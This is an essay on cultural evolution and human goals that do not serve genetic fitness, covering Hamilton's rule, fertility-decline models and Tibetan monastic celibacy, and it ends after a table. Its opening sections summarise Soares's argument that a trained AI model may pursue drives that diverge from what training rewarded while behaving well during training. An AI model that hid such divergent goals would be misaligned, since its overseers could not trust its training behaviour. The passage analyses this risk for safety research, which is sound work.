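# Cultural evolution as a source of human goals that do not serve genetic fitness

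## The argument from human evolution and where culture enters it

Cultural evolution is the change over time in the beliefs, values and practices that people learn from one another. The study of it became mathematical in the 1980s, with books by Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman (1981) and by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1985), according to *Cultural Evolution* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Cultural evolution may help explain why people hold goals that do little for their genes. People give their lives to revolutions, monasteries and moral causes, sometimes forgoing children, even though natural selection produced the brains they use to pursue these goals.

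A person can come to a goal that does not serve genetic fitness by reflecting on what to value, or can adopt it from others. If people adopt it from others, its popularity depends on what makes some ideas and institutions outlast their rivals. The distinction matters to historians and anthropologists, and also to AI researchers, some of whom cite the gap between human goals and genetic success as evidence that a trained AI system may come to pursue things its training never rewarded.

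### People who understand fitness and do not aim at it

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, president of the AI safety organization Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts with the apes that became human. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Both habits left them with more descendants, so natural selection spread the genes behind these appetites, though no ape could have understood the connection. Humans can understand it, but learning the theory does not make them eat and have sex for the sake of their genes. They invent condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of good food with a calculation of genetic fitness.

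Soares expects something similar from AI. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well on some measure. The finished model may have drives that only correlated with a good score during training, as hunger correlated with having descendants, and those drives may stop leading to good scores once the model is capable enough to create new options for itself. He also argues that skill should carry over to new situations better than good aims do. Accurate thinking follows much the same rules everywhere, so many different training tasks teach it. The goal that thinking serves is, in his phrase, a "free parameter", and nothing comparably strong pulls it towards the developers' choice.

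Good behaviour in training reveals little about which kind of mind the training has produced. Soares argued this in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), in answer to the objection that today's models mostly behave helpfully. Suppose an observer of early humans has two theories, one that humans care about reproduction itself and the other that they care about things that happen to lead to it. Both theories predict that cleverer humans will leave more children, so for a very long time the observer has no reason to prefer either. The observer can distinguish them only when someone invents birth control, or when sperm banks open and men don't compete for places in them as they do for places at university.

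This is hard to fault as a remark about people, but *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* lists several published replies that dispute whether it applies to machines. MIRI's *The Problem* concedes that deep learning, the method behind current AI, is much less random than natural selection, but argues that both find simple solutions first and gradually build on them.

### Counting children and other people's children

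"Fitness" in this argument means inclusive fitness, which the biologist William Hamilton defined in the 1960s. It measures how well a person passes on their genes, through their own children and through the extra children their help allows relatives to raise. A relative's extra child counts for less, because the relative shares only some of the helper's genes. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, quote Hamilton's weights of one-half for help to a brother or sister, one-quarter for a half-sibling, and one-eighth for a cousin.

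If a woman who could have raised three children joins a political movement and raises one, she gives up two. Her wages and spare evenings might let her sister raise three more children than the sister could have managed alone. Each niece or nephew counts as half a child, so the three add up to 1.5. That is less than 2, so her way of life reduces her inclusive fitness by the equivalent of half a child. If she had made five extra nieces and nephews possible, the sum would be 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and the same devotion to politics would have increased her inclusive fitness.

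The general form is Hamilton's rule. As Birch (2017) states it in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, natural selection makes a trait more common if and only if *rb* − *c* > 0, where *r* is relatedness, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper. In the example, *r* is one-half, *b* is three or five, and *c* is two.

Two details of the bookkeeping matter later. Each child counts once. If the sister returns the favour, and her help lets the woman raise a second child after all, that child belongs in the sister's sum, because the sister's help made the difference. And the sum needs a baseline. Wild and West write a person's inclusive fitness as the population's average reproductive success, plus *rb* − *c* multiplied by how far the person's behaviour departs from the average. A goal lowers fitness only by comparison with what people without it do. (Birch adds that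 the method strictly requires each person's offspring to divide into separate contributions from separate helpers, which real populations probably satisfy only approximately. For people long dead, about whose babysitting little evidence survives, this is a minor worry.)

### An optimizer with nobody in it

Soares describes natural selection as optimizing apes for inclusive fitness, which can wrongly suggest that someone intended the result. An optimizer is any process that searches among variants and keeps those that score higher on some measure. An engineer testing wing shapes in a wind tunnel does this on purpose, but natural selection does it without anyone in charge. Mutation produces variants, and those that leave more copies become common. Biologists supply the "measure" afterwards as a description, which is why Wild and West say only that organisms look "as if" something had designed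 them to maximize fitness.

Human goals could diverge from fitness because natural selection has no mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in the earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* that a human theorist has to imagine the link between a trait and reproductive success, while natural selection works only through the trait's actual consequences. A taste for sugar spreads if people who have it leave more descendants, and they don't need any concept of descendants for this to happen.

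So far the examples are all appetites, and these are easy to explain. People evolved a taste for sweet food long before there were doughnuts. Evolutionary psychologists explain much modern behaviour in the same way, as an inherited psychology misfiring in surroundings it did not evolve for. The explanation fits ideologies less well. No appetite that humans share with other apes is directed at abolishing private property or at the salvation of strangers on another continent. People who hold such goals have usually learned them from others. Soares's essay mentions culture once, as something his critics bring up to explain how humans overtook other animals, and he declines to pursue it. But culture also influences which goals humans have, and it may explain much of what the argument attributes to genes and appetites.

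### How ideas evolve

In this field, "culture" means any information that people acquire from one another by teaching, imitation or other forms of learning. Vallinder's *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution* includes values and preferences along with recipes and hunting methods. Competing versions of a belief, value or practice are called cultural variants. They evolve if they differ, learners inherit them from earlier holders, and some survive and spread better than others.

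Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, use a simple example to show how little cultural evolution requires. A young hunter who wants to know how long to make his arrows looks at those of the three most successful hunters, say 70, 74 and 78 centimetres, and takes the average, 74. He has inherited a length from them without copying any one of them exactly, and looking only at the best hunters is a form of selection. Luck in hunting and copying errors maintain some variation. If everyone learns this way and there is a best length, the community's arrows will under many conditions converge on it over the generations, even if no one has ever thought about aerodynamics. Cultural evolution is therefore a second mindless optimizer alongside genetic evolution, and it acts on what people know and value instead of on their genes.

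Cultural selection can favor different traits than natural selection does, because ideas travel by more routes than genes. Children get their genes only from their parents, but they get ideas from their parents, from other adults of their parents' generation (oblique transmission) and from people their own age (horizontal transmission). A gene that left its carriers childless and did nothing for their relatives would disappear with them, but a childless schoolteacher can pass a conviction to thirty pupils a year. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and others have worked out how much a value can reduce its carriers' genetic fitness and still spread by such routes. Boyd and Richerson's *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* concludes that learning from people other than parents leaves considerable room for variants that spread while reducing that fitness.

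Cultural variants become more or less common partly by accident. Learners misremember, and a small community can lose a craft when the only two people who know it die. Variants can also spread by natural selection, when the people who hold them survive better and have more children to teach. The other forces that make variants spread or disappear are psychological.

In guided variation, people change an idea through their own learning or reasoning and then pass on the changed version. In biased transmission, they favour some variants over others without changing them. Some biases depend on content, since certain kinds of information, such as gossip about reputations, hold attention better. Others depend on how many people hold a view. If three-fifths of the adults in a village hold a view and a newcomer's chance of adopting it is higher than three-fifths, the newcomer is conforming, and such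 conformity tends to enlarge the majority. People also choose whom to copy. Where skill is hard to judge, learners copy those to whom others defer. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it also explains why celebrity endorsements can sell products such as headphones. The preference for skilled models starts early, and Chudek and colleagues report experiments in which children preferred to learn from a more skilful adult even after seeing that adult deliberately deceive someone.

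Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, distinguish guided variation from biased transmission. Guided variation changes an idea itself and can occur even when everyone holds the same idea. Biased transmission changes only how common each variant is, so it requires at least two variants. In this respect it resembles natural selection, and they accept the term "cultural selection" for it. The term also fits the wider process in which variants become common because they are more easily learned, kept and passed on.

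### How much of the work reflection does

Reflection enters this scheme in two places. A woman who thinks through the morality she grew up with, revises it and teaches her children the revised version is engaged in guided variation. If she compares several creeds and adopts the one with the best arguments, she is exercising content bias. Boyd and Richerson treat such individual decisions as forces that act on a population's ideas alongside other forces. Reason and culture can therefore both help explain an ideology, and one can ask how much its adoption was due to reasoning and how much to the prestige of a teacher, the influence of a majority or the persistence of a church.

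The psychologist Steven Pinker gives reasoning most of the credit for new ideas. He points out that somebody composes a symphony; it does not emerge through the gradual spread of slightly better melodies. In a passage that Boyd and Richerson quote, he grants that models of cultural transmission explain how ideas become popular but denies that they explain where ideas come from. Boyd and Richerson compare his view to a library in which librarians decide what stays on the shelves but only authors can write the books.

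Boyd and Richerson accept that individuals can come up with simple inventions, such as a good knot, by themselves, but they think this account gives individuals far too much credit for complex ones. John Harrison spent 37 years building a clock accurate enough to fix a ship's longitude. Few inventors have contributed more by themselves, yet most of what went into his clock came from generations of clockmakers. Religion is a closer parallel to the goals discussed here. Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, produced a theology very unlike that of other American Protestants, but he did it mostly by combining existing ideas. Boyd and Richerson cite the historian John Brooke, who traced the theology's ingredients (frontier Protestantism, hermetic lore, Masonry, methods of divining for treasure, polygamy) to ideas that had already reached particular families in Vermont and New York, where Smith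 lived.

Pinker is nonetheless right that a doctrine's origin and its popularity need separate explanations. One thinker may devise a doctrine that spreads because a king imposes it, and people may be persuaded by argument to adopt a doctrine that nobody devised.

Content can also come from somewhere other than reasoning or selection. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who worked among the Fang of Cameroon and Gabon, argued that Fang children who learn that ghosts are sentient beings do not need to be taught that ghosts can see or have desires, because they infer this from assumptions that any human child makes about minds. *Culture without copying or selection* (2021) calls the general phenomenon "convergent transformation" and defines it as change in which some alterations of an idea are more likely than others, whether or not they improve the idea and whether or not anyone has had an insight.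 So when many people independently change a doctrine in the same direction, this does not show that they all reasoned their way to the change.

### The price of learning what one cannot check

Boyd and Richerson argue that natural selection could not have produced learners who take only the useful ideas and refuse the rest, which would explain why people are open to ideas that harm their fitness. Their argument is the strongest one linking culture to goals that do not serve the genes.

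They ask the reader to imagine being left on an Arctic beach with driftwood and sealskins and having to build a kayak. Even knowing what a kayak looks like, the reader would almost certainly fail. Inuit, Yupik and Aleut hunters could build boats that weighed less than 15 kilograms and kept up 7 knots in freezing seas because at least eighty generations had preserved the method and passed it on. A boy learning the craft cannot tell whether his father's design is better than the alternatives. He can try one or two changes, but a few trials in changeable weather prove little, and the number of possible combinations of frame, joint and skin is immense. His best course is to copy his elders, including the parts that make no sense to him.

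Vallinder retells the story of an expedition that crossed Australia in 1860, which shows how copying only part of a method can be fatal. The explorers ran out of food and met Aboriginal people who gave them bread made from a plant called nardoo. The explorers then found the plant, ground its seeds and baked their own bread. From their own experience, it seemed a dependable food. But nardoo is indigestible and mildly toxic without an elaborate preparation that they knew nothing about, and they grew weaker on it until some of them died.

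Evolution has often given people a good filter for problems that every generation faces in the same form. An aversion to bitterness, for example, protects them from many poisons. Yet some poisons are not bitter, and acorns are bitter but edible after leaching. A filter that works across many kinds of problem is bound to be rough. An inborn sense for good kayaks would be more accurate, but Arctic conditions vary too much and change too fast for natural selection to produce one, and the same mind also has to learn about oil lamps, snow houses and the manners of its neighbours. Boyd and Richerson conclude that where the best variant is hard to identify, natural selection favours heavy reliance on imitation and low confidence in one's own experience. People who learn this way gain a vast stock of tested knowledge, but they are also credulous, and the imitation that teaches them to build kayaks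 also gives them beliefs that reduce their fitness. Evolution can reduce this risk somewhat, but it cannot remove it without losing the benefit of imitation.

The argument rests mainly on mathematical models, in which copying is beneficial only when individual learning is difficult and the world changes, but not so fast that the elders' knowledge is out of date. Experiments support part of this. Chudek and colleagues cite studies in which people relied more on others when trying things out for themselves was hard, costly or inconclusive. The argument establishes that people will copy some harmful ideas, but it cannot show that any particular creed is one of them, and it leaves open how much harm a population will tolerate.

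Researchers who study how innovations spread have found that people adopt a new practice more readily when they can try it and see its results. A farmer can judge a new hoe within a season. Boyd and Richerson give examples of questions that are much harder to settle this way, including whether witchcraft works, whom to marry and how to divide one's devotion between work and family, since nobody can live two lives and compare them. People mostly follow custom on such matters, and these are also where a mistaken custom can most reduce the number of descendants they leave.

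### Four questions to ask of any goal

An unusual goal might be a misdirected appetite, a conclusion someone reasoned out, or a cultural variant that spread because people readily copied it. Four questions help to tell these apart.

1. Does the goal lower inclusive fitness, and whose? The loss may fall on the person who holds the goal while brothers and sisters gain, and a leader may do well out of a creed that costs the followers dearly. Some goals that look ruinous may turn out to cost nothing once the nieces and nephews are in the sum.

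2. What put its content together? Candidates include one person's reasoning, many small changes by people who never saw the whole, and the assumptions that human minds supply unprompted.

3. What explains its spread? An idea can owe its origin to a philosopher and its following to prestige, to conformity, to the children its holders raise, or to selection among institutions, in which churches, sects or states with certain rules outlast or absorb the others.

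4. Would its holders have reached it by their own reasoning? Boyd and Richerson propose a thought experiment about baboons: move a troop from the wetlands of the Okavango to the Namibian desert, and before long, they predict, it will behave much like the baboons already there, because most of what a baboon needs to know is in its genes. The corresponding test for a human goal is to picture the same people, equally intelligent and equally well informed, growing up among neighbours who had never heard of it. If some of them would still arrive at it by argument, reflection deserves a large share of the credit. If hardly any would, most of the explanation lies with the people they learned it from.

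## How small families spread although they lower fitness

Over the past 200 years, people of many religions, languages and types of economy have cut their families to around two children or fewer. Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, ranks this among the most striking cultural convergences in human history. Tim Lewens's entry *Cultural Evolution* (2013) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Italian women, who went from having about five children each to about two. They could surely have raised more than two to healthy adulthood, and in most countries births fell as people grew richer.

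Family size can fall even if people still like children. A woman who wants to qualify as a surgeon before starting a family may be as fond of children as her grandmother was, but she has her first at 33 and stops at two. Her small family is a side effect of valuing achievement before parenthood. If that value spread because people learned it from one another, then culture has made a human goal common even though it lowers genetic fitness.

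### Imitators instead of children

Many evolutionary researchers doubt that culture could favor behavior that lowers genetic fitness for long. They argue that genes shaped the mind that chooses among cultural variants, and that natural selection at every step kept only the minds that raised genetic fitness. People should therefore mostly choose variants that help their genes. Richerson and Boyd (2000), in *Evolution*, call this the "argument from natural origins" and counter it with their own "dual inheritance argument".

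The dual inheritance argument starts from the fact that natural selection acts on what people learn as well as on their genes. If people pick up drinking and driving from friends, for example, fatal crashes remove both drink-drivers' genes and their influence on people who might have imitated them. Here both kinds of selection work against the habit, but they can also favor different traits, because people can imitate someone who has no children. A value that helps its holders reach influential positions can gain followers through their influence faster than it loses them because its holders have fewer children.

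*A Simple Dual Inheritance Model* (Boyd and Richerson, 1976) had already described the situation as a game between two players, genes and culture. Selection on genes moves behaviour towards what leaves the most children, and selection on culture moves it towards what leaves the most imitators. The process stops when neither player can gain by changing alone, and the result is usually not the best for either. This conflict does not arise among a person's chromosomes, because they all reach the next generation by the same route.

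Their later book *Not by Genes Alone* applies the argument to birth rates, in passages that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Hail Richerson & Boyd*. Modern economies need managers, politicians and other educated professionals. These jobs bring money and status, so competition for them is fierce. People who put off marriage and children to study and work have an advantage, and the people who get these jobs have more than their share of influence over what other people value.

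This only works if people copy more from the successful than the skills that made them successful. There is some evidence that they do. Lewens cites fieldwork by Henrich and Broesch in Fiji, where a person's reputation for success in one activity, such as growing yams, predicted whether others would seek their advice about another, such as fishing. In an experiment described in *Not by Genes Alone*, people who heard an expert's opinion on student activism were as likely to adopt it when the expert specialized in the Ming dynasty as when the expert specialized in activism. However, agreeing with an expert about student activism requires no sacrifice, and neither study shows that people will forgo having a third child because a prestigious person did.

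### An illustration with numbers

A simple model with made-up numbers shows how much influence from outside the family it takes for a value that lowers fertility to spread. Suppose that couples who put achievement first have two children and all other couples have three. People with this value are also three times as likely as others to become teachers. Each child takes its value from a teacher with probability *A*, and otherwise from its parents.

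While the value is rare, its share of the population multiplies each generation by

(1 − *A*)(2/3) + 3*A*.

The first term is what the value keeps through parents, and the second is what it gains through teachers. If children learn only from parents, *A* is zero and the value loses a third of its share every generation. The sum reaches 1 when *A* is 1/7, or when about one child in seven takes its values from a teacher. Above that level, the value spreads even though its carriers have fewer children.

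Its advantage shrinks as it becomes common, because more ambitious people compete with one another for the same posts. When nearly everyone holds it, the few people without it have 3/2 as many children as the rest and are a third as likely to become teachers, so their share multiplies by (1 − *A*)(3/2) + *A*/3. They die out, leaving it to take over completely, only if this factor is less than 1, which requires *A* to exceed 3/7.

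Between 1/7 and 3/7 both values survive. If *p* is the share of adults who put achievement first, the share in the next generation is

(1 − *A*) × 2*p*/(3 − *p*) + *A* × 3*p*/(1 + 2*p*),

where the two fractions are the carriers' share of all children born and their share of all teachers. The population stops changing when *p* = (7*A* − 1)/2. At *A* = 0.3 that is 55 per cent. Carriers then produce only 45 per cent of the children but fill 79 per cent of the teaching posts, and the two effects balance.

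| Chance of learning the value from a teacher (*A*) | Growth per generation while rare | Share after eight generations, starting from 1% | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 0.90 | 0.4% | 0% |
| 0.3 | × 1.37 | 9% | 55% |
| 0.6 | × 2.07 | 60% | 100% |

Eight generations is about 200 years, roughly how long the worldwide fall in births has taken. At *A* = 0.3, most people eventually adopt the value, but far too slowly to match that fall. Either people outside the family have had much more influence than *A* = 0.3 implies, or adults have also learned from people their own age, which can change minds several times within one generation.

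The model also assumes that children don't favour the majority view, and Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman found that this assumption matters a great deal. Lewens explains that if Italian women had adopted whichever family size was most common around them, learning from others would not have been enough to overcome natural selection. For small families to spread, women had to be willing to have them when only a few of their acquaintances did.

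### Schools, relatives and the woman called Nicola

In the illustration *A* is fixed, but schooling may raise it. Colleran describes a model by Ihara and Feldman in which parents pass on a taste for education to their children. Children who get more education spend more time under the influence of teachers and less under that of parents, so a preference for small families can spread along with the taste for schooling. Borenstein and colleagues extended the idea to a network of communities and found that a poorly educated group can adopt the small-family norm from better-educated neighbours, even if its own level of schooling would not have produced the norm in isolation.

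Lesley Newson and her co-workers studied the family's declining influence. Relatives, unlike friends, have a genetic interest in one another's children. According to their kin-influence hypothesis, conversation among relatives therefore slightly favours having children. When people move away for work and study, they hear less of it, and over time the family size that people generally consider proper gets smaller. This can happen without anyone arguing against children, as long as most of the people one talks to don't mind either way.

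Newson, Postmes and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 379 women, most of them British (*Influences on Communication about Reproduction*, 2006). Each read a story in which a childless woman, Nicola, asks an older woman, Barbara, whether she should have a baby. Depending on the version, Barbara was Nicola's mother or a friend, Nicola was in her early twenties or early thirties, and Nicola's circumstances were easy (a happy marriage and enough money) or difficult (a dying husband, or no partner). Each participant wrote Barbara's reply and then said what she herself thought Nicola should do.

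When Nicola's husband was dying, which would make raising a child difficult, women who had played her mother were about a quarter as likely as those who had played her friend to think she should get pregnant. When raising a child would be easy, they were about twice as likely to think so. Newson and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards whatever gives a daughter the best chance of raising children successfully.

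The result supports the hypothesis less well than it first seems to. "Mothers" were clearly more cautious than friends in hard circumstances, but their greater enthusiasm in easy ones could have been due to chance. The difference also appeared only in participants' private beliefs. The hypothesis is about what people tell each other, but the replies participants wrote for Barbara did not reliably differ between mothers and friends. The authors plausibly suggest that in real life beliefs become apparent over many conversations, but they didn't test this. Prevailing norms had a far larger effect. Participants were about a tenth as likely to answer yes to a single woman planning a child alone as to the wife of the dying man.

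The paper models how a weak bias can still matter if it accumulates. Parents tilt what they teach towards large families, and non-parents tilt it towards small ones. If the two tilts are equally strong, and we ignore the extra children of people with large-family norms, the share of people who favour large families eventually matches the parents' share of influence. If parents' influence falls from 90 per cent to 30, the share who favour large families eventually does too. Under these assumptions, the remaining gap shrinks each generation by a fraction equal to the tilt, so with a tilt of 5 per cent it takes about fourteen generations to close half the gap. To explain a change that took three or four generations, the tilt would have to be closer to 20 per cent, or people would have to revise their views several times in a lifetime.

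Colleran also objects that relatives do not always encourage births. Studies of how kin affect fertility give highly varied results, and family members conflict over who should have children and when.

### Whether small families pay off later

All this assumes that small families lower fitness, which may not be true. A couple who raise two children instead of five can give each more food, schooling and property, and better-off children may go on to have more children of their own. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) used church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and reported evidence of a trade-off between the number of children and their success.

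Testing whether small families lower fitness in a modern society requires records of several generations, which are rare. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) used such records for 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. Nearly all of these people and their descendants could be traced through Swedish registers to the end of 2009.

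Small families brought social success. People from families with one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families with seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. Most of these advantages extended to the original parents' great-grandchildren, and the advantages were largest in families that were already well off.

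These advantages did not lead to more descendants. Among people born in 1915–1929, those who had more children also had more grandchildren and great-grandchildren. The relationship was almost linear, with no sign that a moderate number of children was best. Goodman and colleagues also estimated each person's long-term genetic contribution by adding up the future children that all living descendants could expect to have, weighted by their relatedness to that person. This estimate correlated strongly with the person's number of children (0.84). People had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than would have maximized their genetic contribution.

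The study covers one region of a country with an unusually strong welfare state, and it counts only direct descendants, so it leaves out any extra children a childless woman helped her sister raise. Such help is unlikely to make up for having a small family, though. A woman would need two extra nieces or nephews to offset each child she did not have, and in a generation that averaged 1.7 children, few sisters can have had many extra children because of her help. Low fertility in modern Sweden very probably lowers inclusive fitness.

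### Costs, drives and copying

Small families could lower fitness without culture being the cause. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan explains them mostly by how parents weigh the costs of raising children. As Goodman and colleagues describe his theory, natural selection gave people a desire for wealth and status, for themselves and their children, because for most of history these led to surviving offspring. Modern labour markets reward education almost without limit, so parents who want their children to do well invest more in each child and have fewer. This theory predicts the Swedish results, in which small families gained only status.

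The parents Kaplan describes could each decide to have few children by their own reasoning, without copying anyone, and reflection would then explain much of the decision. But the costs they weigh depend on what other people think a child needs. Newson and colleagues give the example of a couple who stop at two children because they can afford only three bedrooms and believe, like the people around them, that every child should have one.

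Economic constraints also matter. The economist Claudia Goldin notes in *Downside of Fertility* that the few sustained rises in birth rates in recent history followed major economic downturns or wars, as in the United States after 1939. When Nicolae Ceaușescu suddenly banned abortion in Romania in 1967, births rose sharply, but the rise did not last. Romanians seem to have found other ways to limit family size, though this doesn't explain why they wanted small families.

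A third explanation is that people evolved to want sex and status rather than a particular number of children, and contraception has separated sex from births. This explanation requires neither calculation nor copying. Soares gives it in his essay on AI, citing the invention of condoms. Irons (2009), in *The Intertwined Roles of Genes and Culture in Human Evolution*, agrees with Richerson and Boyd that modern fertility is too low to serve genetic fitness, but sees merit in attributing it to evolved drives that no longer serve fitness in a new environment. He complains that dual inheritance theorists have collected little data designed to test their models, while the evolved-drives explanation has led to a good deal of research.

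Colleran points out that withdrawal, which requires no technology, was important in many fertility declines, so new contraceptives can't fully explain them. Other novelties, such as mass schooling and careers open to strangers, could also make evolved drives misfire. But the habit of copying prestigious people is itself an evolved drive, so a theory of misfiring drives can easily include the cultural explanation. The two theories differ on whether people would have had fewer children without examples to follow.

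Most of the available evidence does not settle whether prestige copying or parental investment explains the spread of small families. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position*, a study of Chilean women past childbearing age, found that those in higher social positions had fewer children, which both explanations predict. Colleran reports that social network studies have produced mixed results on how much contraceptive use spreads by social learning.

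Births fell first in better-educated groups and then among their neighbours at lower and lower levels of economic development, especially where the groups shared a language, ethnicity or religion. If couples were responding only to their own costs, it is not obvious why a shared language would help the decline spread.

The Amish and the Hutterites, Anabaptist communities in North America, have large families even though they live in rich countries and have considerable wealth. *Not by Genes Alone* attributes this to customs that shut out influences other modern people are exposed to. These communities are an imperfect natural test of the effect of wealth, because they also keep their children out of professional careers, which spares parents the cost of preparing them for such work. The comparison still shows that prosperity alone does not make people want only two children.

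Copying probably explains the spread of small families better than their origin. Most of the cultural models that Colleran reviews start by assuming that high-status people have fewer children, and then show how others come to do the same. Competition for careers and the cost of preparing children for them seem to explain why the elite were the first to have fewer children better than copying does.

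### Whether the genes would push back

If people who copy others have so many fewer descendants as a result, we might expect natural selection to weaken the tendency to copy. The anthropologist Alan Rogers examined the general question in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), using an imaginary species, the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps find out for themselves how best to behave in their current environment, at some loss of fitness, while others copy a member of the previous generation. The environment changes from time to time.

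When copiers are rare, they do well, because nearly everyone they copy has recently learned the information firsthand. As copiers multiply, they increasingly copy each other, and their information gets older. Natural selection keeps favouring them until copying is no better than learning for oneself. At that point the average individual is no fitter than if copying had never evolved. So a capacity for culture can evolve by natural selection without making the species any better off.

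Rogers then asked how closely behaviour would match what suits the genes. In his model the correlation between behaviour and environment is

*r* = (efficiency of individual learning) / (efficiency of social learning),

where efficiency means the fraction of the possible benefit that a learner can expect to obtain. If learning alone secures 70 per cent of the benefit and copying secures 80, *r* is 0.88, and a biologist who ignored culture would still explain about three-quarters of the variation in behaviour. If learning alone secures only 20 per cent, *r* drops to 0.25 and the biologist explains about 6 per cent. Rogers suggests that the choice of which foods to gather may be of the former kind, because conditions change fast and foragers have to judge for themselves, while hunting techniques may be of the latter.

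Family size seems more like hunting techniques, because people can hardly learn about it by trial and error. Rogers's formula would therefore imply that genetic selection does little to constrain what people learn about it. This is only suggestive, because Rogers warns that the model is probably a poor guide to social behaviour, where the best choice depends on what others do. The model also leaves out cultural selection, since every individual in it is equally likely to become a teacher.

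In their early model, Boyd and Richerson limited how far culture could reduce genetic fitness. Single traits may settle far from the genetic optimum, but culture as a whole must help fitness at least as much as it harms it, or genes that make people rely less on culture would spread. A family norm that lowers fitness can survive because the same openness to learning from others also brings medicine and agriculture.

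Selection can also act through families without any genetic change. Kolk and colleagues, whose work Colleran summarizes, modelled a population in which 80 per cent start with a latent preference for low fertility. If children faithfully adopt their parents' preferences, the descendants of people who like large families eventually outnumber everyone else. Small families last only if new ways of life that favour them keep appearing and children often develop preferences unlike their parents'. On this view, today's low birth rates could be permanent or long-lasting but temporary, depending on how well groups like the Amish keep their children in the group.

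### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson accepts most of the prestige explanation. He had earlier proposed a version in which wealthy parents with few children can give each a better start, and others copy the habits of the resulting elite. He now thinks that version fits earlier centuries better, and that long preparation for careers fits the present. But he finds Richerson and Boyd strangely uninterested in why a change that lowers fitness so much has continued for so long.

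His own answer, which he develops in the essay *Beware Cultural Drift*, is that selection among whole cultures has weakened. There were once a great many small, poor cultures, and one that took up ruinous values was likely to starve or lose out to its neighbours. Today a few very large and rich cultures copy one another and seldom collapse, while their values change faster than before. Little now weeds out the bad changes, so values wander away from what would keep a culture going. Low fertility is his main example. (Biologists use "drift" for changes due to chance alone. Hanson's term also covers changes that activists or prestigious people bring about on purpose.)

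If cultures changed only at random, some should have moved towards larger families, but societies with very different histories have nearly all moved towards smaller ones. This points to a common pressure, such as competition for educated work. Hanson could reply that the thing to explain is why nothing has stopped the fall in births, and that weak selection among cultures would explain this whatever started it.

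Low fertility may also help societies while it lowers the fitness of their members. One hypothesis that Colleran lists is that groups compete for development, resources and immigrants, and groups with small families win. A country that educates its few children well and attracts workers from abroad can outdo a more fertile neighbour for a long time. Selection among societies would then favour low fertility, which Hanson takes as a sign that such selection is failing. It is uncertain how long this could continue, because birth rates are falling in most of the places that immigrants leave.

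Others reject Hanson's standard, inclusive fitness. We can use it to predict which ways of life will have descendants, but a man who wants no children has made no mistake by failing to maximize it. The same seems true of a culture that values other things. Hanson's warning has more force for people who want someone to hold their culture's values in 200 years. They have a reason to worry about birth rates even if they don't care about their genes, unless they can count on persuading other people's children to adopt those values.

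## Whether religious celibacy lowers fitness

Lifelong religious celibacy is widespread, with forms in Christianity, Buddhism, Hinduism, Jainism and Sufi Islam. A monk who keeps his vows has no children, but because he claims no land and supports no wife, he may leave more for his brothers. Any extra children they raise as a result count towards his inclusive fitness, so celibacy may not lower it overall. The biologist Robert Trivers speculated in 1974 that parents might gain from having a celibate child. Studies of European priests and nobles left this open, because they did not show whether celibates' parents and siblings had more descendants than other people.

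### Monks and their brothers in western China

*Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (Micheletti, Ge and colleagues, 2022) examines this question among Amdo Tibetans, Buddhist farmers and herders in China's Gansu Province. Property there passes mainly from father to son, and monks do not inherit. Until recently, parents often sent a son to the local monastery between the ages of seven and ten. Monks make up about 15 per cent of local males, according to *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

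The researchers surveyed 530 households in 21 villages in 2017 and recorded 268 living monks and five nuns. They compared people born in the same decade and adjusted for the number of yaks the household owned and its distance from the county capital. Among 934 men, those with a monk for a brother had 1.75 times as many children as those whose brothers were all laymen. Men with a monk for a brother had about as many children as men with no brothers, which suggests that a monk helps his brothers mainly by not needing a share of the property. Wives of monks' brothers had their first child 1.3 years earlier than other women. Monks' sisters had no more children than other women with brothers, but this comparison included only 174 women and could have missed a substantial difference.

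In the most important comparison for parents, which covered 2,269 living and dead fathers, those with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as those without.

An earlier analysis of the same villages, *Monks relax sibling competition over parental resources in Tibetan populations* (Zhou, Ge, Micheletti and colleagues, 2022), had found that boys with an older brother were more likely to become monks, and that men with a monk brother were wealthier than men with only lay brothers. These findings fit an explanation based on family property. That explanation fits less well with the finding that the number of yaks a household owned did not predict how many children a man had. However, the yak counts were only from 2017, and households may have owned a different number when the parents made their decision.

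### When sending one son pays

A couple might have two sons and a farm that would support four children if one son inherited all of it. Whether sending the younger son to a monastery would increase the parents' fitness depends on how many children each son could raise on half the farm. The parents are equally related to all their grandchildren, but each brother is half as closely related to the other's children as to his own, so four nephews and nieces contribute as much to a monk's inclusive fitness as two children of his own would.

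| Children that half the farm supports | Grandchildren if both sons marry | Elder brother | Parents | Younger brother |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5 | gains from a monk | lose | loses |
| 1.8 | 3.6 | gains | gain | loses |
| 1.2 | 2.4 | gains | gain | gains |

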